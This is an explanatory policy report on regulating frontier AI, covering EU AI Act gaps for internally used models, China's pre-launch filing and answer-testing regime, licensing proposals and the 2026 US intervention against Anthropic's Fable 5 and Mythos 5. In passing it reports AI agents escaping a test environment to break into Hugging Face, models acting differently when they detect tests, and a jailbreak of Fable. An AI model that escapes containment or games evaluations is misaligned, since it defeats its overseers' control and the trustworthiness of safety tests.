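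Politics may be a bigger obstacle to a recall. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most frontier developers are American, so to order a recall, the EU would need both technical evidence and a willingness to risk a trade dispute.

A company can also avoid the Commission by selling only outside the European Union. If Heron's developer releases it only in the United States, Europeans lose a useful product but still face much of the risk, because a criminal in another country could use Heron to attack a hospital in Lyon. The Act's power depends on access to the European market, so it protects Europeans better from models sold there than from models sold only elsewhere.

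### Models a company keeps for itself

Product safety laws usually take effect when a company puts something on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines AI models that a company uses internally but has not put on the market. Staff often use versions of a model with fewer safeguards and more access than any customer would get. Such a model might read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders see none of this, whereas they can learn about a released model from user reports, news coverage and independent tests.

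The AI Act covers AI *systems* that a company puts into service "for own use", but it covers general-purpose *models* only when a company places them on the EU market. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this distinction. Kwon and Casper think a passage in the Act's preamble closes most of the gap, because it treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always do this when they give a model tools and set it to work.

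This reading is plausible, but preambles guide judges without binding them. The route also depends on the company using the system in the EU, so a model used only by staff in San Francisco would probably not be covered.

Systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research are also exempt, though this exemption should not cover a model that helps to develop commercial products. A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. OpenAI was only testing the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, so the second exemption may well have applied to it.

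OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires companies to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. But the Code applies only to models that already fall under the Act, so European law on this kind of accident is unsettled.

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with laws in California and New York and with a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act:

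| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | When must the company reassess or report? | What can officials see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, if the company uses the model in the EU | When abilities change materially, as the company judges | A general framework and incident reports; the detailed Model Report only once the model is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" internal use has no definition | Every quarter, and when the company's own criteria require it | Summaries, but not the test data behind them |
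| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Similar summaries, and a register of large developers |
| US Senate bill | Developers must hand over material on request, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company | No clear trigger for internal changes | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

A shared weakness is that companies decide when a model has changed enough to matter. An internal model can change every day. If a company tests it in January and then adds training, tools and permissions throughout February, each change may look minor, but by March the model can do things nobody has assessed.

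Officials can demand detailed information about a dangerous internal model only if they already know it exists. New York's register identifies developers but not the models they run internally.

The paper suggests basing duties on what a model does inside the company, such as whether it has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. That is a better test than whether the company calls its work research. This test also relies on information from the company, so Kwon and Casper consider a cruder alternative, in which the duties apply once a model's internal use exceeds a set amount of computing power. Officials could check this more easily, though it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. For models already in use, companies could keep logs of every significant change for inspectors to read.

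### Does the Act cost Europe innovation?

Critics say the Act makes it slower and more expensive to build AI in Europe, and the EU has partly agreed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, acknowledges "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". A year earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties.

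Europeans have also had to wait for products. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the US. In 2024 Meta said it would not release an image-reading version of its Llama model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. If the privacy law had this effect on small developers, AI rules might have a similar one.

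But little of this evidence is about the model rules. The amending regulation attributes the burden to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments for the high-risk rules. The EU postponed those rules but let enforcement of the model rules begin on time. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta was in a privacy dispute over using Europeans' posts to train AI. App developers are also numerous and often tiny, whereas few companies build models above the 10^25 threshold.

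Europe was already behind in AI before the Act could have slowed it down. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly three years before the Act's duties for models applied. Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, signed the Code even though it had asked for the pause. California, New York and Illinois now require safety frameworks too, so Europe's requirement adds less work for a company that must write one anyway.

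The innovation argument is strongest for companies just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, which implies about $10 million for 10^25 at 2024 prices, and computing has become cheaper since. If compliance cost $2 million, it would add 20% to the cost of a $10 million training run but only 0.2% to that of a $1 billion run. The EU's presumption has no revenue test like California's to spare smaller companies.

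The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes, and it can accept a company's argument that a model is harmless. It would be sensible to use both powers generously for start-ups with models well behind the frontier. That would remove much of the cost to European companies and free a small office to examine the few models it might need to recall.

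## Approval before release: China's filing system and proposals to license frontier models

In China, a company cannot release a model until officials have examined it themselves, whereas the European Union lets a company release a model on the day it reports its tests. The Chinese system is approval regulation in practice, though it mostly screens what chatbots say. Proposals elsewhere would license frontier models to prevent catastrophes, which are much harder to test for.

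### Who has to file in China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If such a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

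The phrase about public opinion generally covers any chatbot or image generator open to the public, not just those dealing with news or politics. Bit Wise based this finding, in *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

On paper, filing isn't a licence, because the Measures refer back to an older rule on recommendation algorithms that lets a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that in practice many firms merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account. Officials get access to a model before its launch and can keep it offline.

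According to Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗*, an app that directly calls a model already on file needs only a registration with the local CAC office. A company that trains its own model, or substantially retrains another, generally needs the full filing. No public rule specifies how much retraining counts as substantial.

### Six steps to a filing number

The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the full procedure:

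1. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and collects a form.
2. It prepares its documents, including its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model, writes a report and sets up test accounts for officials.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office, which checks the documents and tests the model.
5. If the model passes, the provincial office sends the file to the national CAC. If not, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again.
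6. The national CAC repeats the review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

The company has to supply some accounts with its extra moderation filters on and some with them off. This is a good feature because it lets officials see how the model behaves without the filters.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and reapply. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies have given up or are still trying.

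A newly developed model usually takes two to five months to review, according to Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, *China’s AI Landscape*. GMT8 Press reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) that Beijing had cut its average from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance. Large foreign companies also wait. Apple's AI service for Chinese iPhones, which will use models from Alibaba and Baidu, completed its filing on 8 July 2026 but hadn't launched a week later, according to UDN's *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了*.

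By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui (2025) reported that 64 services had filed by December 2023 and 302 by a year later. Subsidies account for some of the growth. Dozens of cities pay companies for each filing, and one Shanghai district offers up to 5 million yuan (about $715,000).

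Under the Measures, officials can order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, with failure to file among its first targets. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, though Mondaq doesn't give a separate count of unfiled ones.

### What the Chinese test measures

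The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, describes how to test a model's answers. The company builds three banks of questions, and the tester draws a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
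| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The third question bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every awkward question. It covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and a chatbot has to discuss them acceptably. The company must refresh all three banks every month.

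An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and pornography. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A strict official could fit some of these dangers under broad headings, such as endangering national security. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in 2024 by the standards committee behind the test, discusses them but isn't binding.

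Adding a category for weapons wouldn't be enough, because the 90% pass mark is an average over all the risks. An average is a reasonable way to measure how often a chatbot offends people, but even one useful answer about a weapon that could kill thousands is too many. Suppose the standard gained a 32nd risk, help with biological weapons, with 20 questions (the minimum for the less political categories) in a bank of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that answered all ten with working instructions would lose one percentage point and could still pass this part of the test.

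Officials may ask harder questions in their own tests, which are secret. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected those tests to put content first. Police inspections in 2026 suggest that companies have the same priority. The Ministry of Public Security found that most operators of filed and registered services concentrated on making their models produce fewer wrong statements and had little verifiable control over how outputs and data were used. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reported that the ministry called filing "an entry procedure, not proof of safety" (in translation). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局* reported that more than 200 services hadn't met China's basic cybersecurity requirements.

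The system also misses much of what happens after the first filing. Qian found that the registry lists model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry even though only R1 caused a sensation. After an important update, the standard requires only that the company itself retest the model. The Measures also exempt research and internal use as long as the public has no access, so a Chinese company would not have needed a filing to run a test like the one during which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

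China has shown that a state can approve more than a thousand AI services before launch while its AI industry keeps growing. But it has made these reviews easier by testing mainly for faults that an official can spot by reading a service's answers.

### Early proposals for a licence

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for controls on frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a company can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly. Governments would therefore need safety standards, enough information about how companies were developing models, and a way to enforce the standards. They considered licensing one option for enforcement and recognised that it could burden innovation.

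In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) developed the idea in more detail, proposing that the largest projects need approval both before training and before deployment. Salvador also listed work that governments should do before they apply approval regulation to frontier models, so the paper supports preparing for licensing as much as imposing it.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider licences for training a model, publishing its weights and offering it as a hosted service. They draw on three American regulators:

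- The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, and separately approves the manufacture of copies.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. The reactor must have features that prevent accidents. For AI, these might include isolating a model from outside networks and preventing it from copying itself out.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a medicine from laboratory work through human trials to review, and monitors it after it goes on sale.

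The aircraft comparison works while a model stays the same, because every copy of its weights is identical. It works less well once a customer gives the model new tools, which is like an airline fitting its own engines.

The nuclear comparison fits the incidents of 2026 best. A reactor can harm people who aren't its customers, so the state requires a licence before it starts up. A similar licence for AI could have made OpenAI prove that its test environment was secure before it ran agents with their safeguards off. However, engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do from well-understood physics, which nobody can do for a frontier model.

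### Why approval works for medicines

Medicines are the most popular comparison because the FDA's decision is based on experiments. Suppose a company that wants to sell a drug for high blood pressure recruits 2,000 adults with the condition, randomly gives half of them the drug and the other half a placebo, and measures everyone's blood pressure after a year. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between them is probably due to the drug. The FDA can then approve that drug, at that dose, for people like those in the trial.

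Drug approval works because the trial measures a defined effect in a defined population. It also helps that the pill on sale is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, and that a patient's arteries respond to it the same way whether or not a regulator is watching.

Some of this carries over to AI. A company can freeze a model's weights and give officials the version it plans to release. Officials can also define a single effect to measure, such as how much Heron improves a beginner's chance of planning a biological weapon. A randomised trial could then support a decision about that one danger.

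Approval also works for AI systems with a narrow purpose. Salvador notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. If a system only looks for tumours in X-rays, its testers know who will use it and on which patients, and what counts as a mistake.

A general-purpose model has no such list of uses. The same model may write a wedding speech and search a company's network for weaknesses. Some users try to make it misbehave, and they will keep looking until they find a request the testers didn't think of. A trial with cooperative volunteers can't represent these users. The people at risk also include bystanders, who don't appear in a trial of the model's users.

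Models can also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. A model that is more cautious than usual will look safer than it is, and one that is bolder, as GPT-6 Astra may have been in the UK institute's simulated attacks, will look more dangerous.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, when no failures occur, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials. So if a model passes 100,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over a billion requests. The bound holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones.

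Medicines don't fully meet the ideal conditions either. Doctors prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved, and some side effects become visible only after millions of people have taken a drug. But a bad drug usually harms the people who take it, a few at a time, and the FDA can withdraw it. No one can recall a model once its weights are public, and one failure could harm thousands of people.

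### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about an "FDA for AI"

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if governments simply copied the FDA's approach.

One doubt is whether the regulator would be approving the weights, the chatbot built around them or each new version. A company may need a new licence every few weeks if each licence covers only the version tested, but if it covers later versions too, the tests soon become out of date. China has in effect chosen the second option, since its filings cover whole model families.

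They also doubt that anyone can put probabilities on the worst harms. A drug trial estimates the chance of a known side effect, but a regulator of frontier AI may not know which harms to consider, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. Tests would then give the regulator no basis for choosing between refusing every model it couldn't show to be safe and approving every model it couldn't show to be dangerous.

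The harms may also spread. One infected computer can infect others, and thieves can copy stolen weights indefinitely, so a mistaken approval could do far more damage than the first accident. This is a reason to be stricter before release, but it also makes the risk harder to measure in a small trial.

Finally, the work of building an AI system is divided among many companies. One trains a model, another retrains it for banks, and a third turns it into an agent with access to accounts. Each step could be safe by itself even if the resulting system is dangerous. Licensing only the first company would leave out what the other two did, but requiring licences for all three kinds of company would bring in thousands of small businesses.

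Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they think governments could learn from lighter regulation and better tests before they decide. Waiting is sensible if there is time, though the same uncertainty also makes it risky. A narrower licence would avoid some of their objections. It could cover only the few most capable models and a short list of dangers, and require proof that the company can contain the model and switch it off. Officials would still have to judge the evidence, but they wouldn't have to certify that a model was safe for every purpose.

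### Would licences protect established companies?

Critics say that licences entrench incumbents. Besides the danger of regulatory capture, licensing delays releases, and a delay costs a newcomer more than an established company. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and has nothing on the market would spend $200 million during a four-month review, before its first sale. An established competitor would face the same review for its next model but could keep selling its current one.

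The Chinese figures count against the strongest version of this claim. The number of filed services has grown about twentyfold in under three years, and Qian found that private companies dominate the registry, including start-ups such as MiniMax and Z.ai. But the comparison is imperfect because Chinese cities subsidise applicants, and a set of content questions costs much less than a serious test for biological weapons.

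China's two routes may also favour large developers. A small company that builds on a filed model needs only a local registration, whereas one that trains its own faces the full review. This makes it easy to enter the market for apps, but encourages newcomers to depend on an established company's model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu also helped to draft the test standard that their future competitors must meet.

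A frontier licence outside China would apply to companies that can already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so its fees would keep few of them out, and the wait for approval would matter more. A firm deadline for the regulator would limit the delay, but if models were approved automatically when the regulator missed it, those that are hardest to assess would also get through.

### The free-speech objection

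The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech before it happens. If AI models or their answers count as speech, requiring government permission to release a model could be unconstitutional.

Mark and Scher think protection as speech depends on which part of the model the rule restricts. In the 1990s a developer named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. The courts treated its source code, which people can read and discuss, as speech. However, an appeals court declined to extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher liken a model's weights to object code, because engineers don't exchange ideas by discussing trillions of numbers one by one. The algorithms used to train a model are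 more likely to be protected. The law remains unsettled, because the Bernstein rulings don't bind other courts and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

A model's answers probably have some protection as speech. The model has no rights of its own, but people can use it to speak, and others have a right to listen.

American courts could still uphold a licence requirement, because they allow some permit systems that affect speech if they have four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A system like China's would have difficulty meeting the requirement for a prompt decision, because a company there can keep adjusting and reapplying indefinitely.

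The court would also consider what the licensing test measures. If officials test whether an agent breaks into other people's computers, they are judging its conduct, regardless of the words it uses. The government would then need to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. If they test whether a chatbot explains how to make a biological weapon, they are judging the content of its text. The rule would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard called strict scrutiny that few laws meet.

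Mark and Scher think a rule on biological weapons could. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that either of the groups in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher were less confident about a rule on loss of control, a risk some judges might find too abstract. They wrote that in 2025, and a government lawyer could now cite the break-in at Hugging Face as a concrete example, although a judge might answer that it did little damage.

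Critics could reply that speech and conduct are hard to separate in a system that acts by producing text. Training a model to pass a safety test may also unintentionally change how the model discusses politics. Mark and Scher answer that the purpose is to prevent catastrophic misuse, and that better understanding of models could reduce the side effects. The second point is optimistic, and a short, specific list of dangers is a more practical protection. Officials who can refuse a model for vaguely "harmful" answers could use that power against opinions they dislike, and China's list of 31 risks shows how easily a safety test can include political loyalty.

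The constitutional requirement for clear standards raises Carpenter and Ezell's problem again. An agency that can't define an unacceptable risk will struggle to write a rule that a court will accept, or to defend a refusal when the company sues. A requirement to keep test agents off the open internet would be much easier to defend than a general requirement that a model be safe.

Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than free speech protections. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, so a federal licence would require a new law. The agency would then have to write detailed rules, and the required procedures may be so slow that its tests are out of date before the first company applies.

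## June 2026: the US government intervenes in the release of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

No American law gives officials a general power to approve a frontier model before its release or recall it afterwards. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks. It also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

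### Why the administration changed its mind

Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI on his first day back in office, and his officials resisted most ideas that might slow the industry. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed what its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do. It had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

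Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. This was a cautious release, but it also showed officials that such tools existed and that someone less careful might soon have one. A law firm's summary on Mondaq attributes the change of policy to Mythos and similar models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

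Officials first considered a stricter order. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, Tom's Hardware reported. Trump rejected a later draft on 21 May. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, though some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order set the limit at 30 days.

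### The executive order of 2 June

The order, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing process. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian ones. The process works like this:

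1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
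5. The developer and the government choose those early partners together.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model like Heron, which is dangerous only because it helps with biological weapons, would fall outside the scheme. The 30 days are also a maximum. They end when the first partners get the model, so the public launch may come much later.

Every step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises requiring a licence or any other permission to release a model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, secured that language because he feared that licensing would lead to regulatory capture by the biggest laboratories, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

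But the clause only stops officials from using this section of the order to create a licence. They can still use other laws, and the order expressly preserves the agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department, which the order had given only a consulting role, used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5's three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, went to the public. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected. The company later said it had received explicit approval.

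On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". Dario Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

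The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, including those among its own employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

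### What officials feared

Officials gave their reasons mostly through the press. They mainly feared that anyone could unlock Mythos's hacking ability through Fable. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. If so, the order was partly meant to give the government time for that work, and even a short delay could help.

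Officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had removed that customer without needing a threat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported new suspicions in June but could not establish which organisation had used the model or how it had gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

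Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the intervention. He said that a partner both sides trusted had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon*). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

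### Can using a chatbot be an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence if goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

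Both grounds were open to challenge. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's control. A user in Toronto would receive answers over the internet, but no copy of the model. The Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export unless the technology itself was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have that power. The rule about military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national.

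Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that models with public weights have so far not been subject to export controls. Oddly, this makes export controls easiest for the government to use against hosted models, which the company can still repair or switch off, and hardest to use against models whose release nobody can undo.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has engineers in Canada, sued in June but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The Commerce Department could therefore issue a similar order, and a company that wanted to challenge it would have to bring a new case.

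### What the tests showed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

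Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

The underlying disagreement was about how much Fable added to the danger other models already posed. Suppose keeping Fable offline costs $0.5 billion and a serious cyberattack would cost $50 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. The reduction could be that large if the jailbreak unlocked abilities that only Mythos had, but it would be close to zero if the jailbreak gave attackers only what GPT-5.5 already offered.

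Anthropic had the stronger argument on the available evidence. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check its side. Officials could also reasonably have treated a small jailbreak as a warning that a larger one was possible. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set.

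### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations, many of which run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic changed one of Fable's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block risky requests. A stricter classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but wrongly blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic had already made Fable's classifiers stricter than any it had used before. The updated classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding work.

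The change may not have improved security much. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the government forced a change that its own testers might not have considered urgent.

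Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The company also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research.

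Several of these are sensible safeguards, and earlier testing might have caught the problem before the launch. But the government obtained them while keeping Anthropic's best product off the market, and no other developer has to make the same promises. Four weeks after an order ruled out using the new framework to require approval, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

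Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, so that future disputes are less improvised. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first measure, since other models could do the same work. A score wouldn't settle whether to withdraw a model, but if the scale had existed in June, officials and the company would at least have argued about the same four questions.

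### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A small group of partners got the models first, and OpenAI shared their details with officials, according to the news site TechCentral. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict access to partners the government approved.

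| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Order requiring an export licence | Request to limit access |
| Stated legal basis | Export law | None |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before the public release |
| Who could use the model | Nobody at first; selected US organisations could use Mythos after two weeks | A small group of partners known to the government |
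| What ended or was expected to end it | Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June | OpenAI expected wider access in the "coming weeks" |

The request was much gentler than the order and better timed, since no customer lost a tool they already relied on. But it is hard to call OpenAI's agreement voluntary, because the company had just seen its main rival lose its best model within a day of refusing a similar request. After the order against Anthropic, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and an official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

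OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman wrote that thorough safety testing was reasonable but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The objection is fair. Officials can use tests to learn how dangerous a model is, but when they decide which companies may use it, they also give those companies an advantage over their competitors.

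### What the shutdown cost

Legion told the court that it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its software development, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. As the plaintiff, Legion had reason to exaggerate, and it was still in business when it dropped the suit two weeks later. Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8, although Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some would first have to check whether their contracts and data rules allowed it.

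Officials wanted time to secure American systems, but the shutdown also took away one of the best tools for doing so, at least from organisations outside the government. Glasswing partners were using Mythos to find weaknesses in important software, and none could use Mythos 5 for this between 12 and 26 June.

Abroad, the intervention mainly damaged trust. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Several European politicians called for AI that Washington could not switch off. If Europe builds more of its own models as a result, the US government will have less influence over the next dangerous release.

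Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, raised the separate problem that laboratories may now tell the government less. A company that shares a weakness in its model risks losing the product. The June order did not follow a disclosure by Anthropic, but it gives companies much the same reason not to volunteer bad news. Australia's planned protection for companies that report incidents promptly is meant to avoid this problem.

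### Testing in secret

The agencies finished the framework in August, but the government has kept it secret. Classifying the benchmark makes sense, because attackers would learn from published tests which abilities officials worry about most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The reason for keeping the rest secret is less clear. Officials could withhold the test questions and still publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can contest it.

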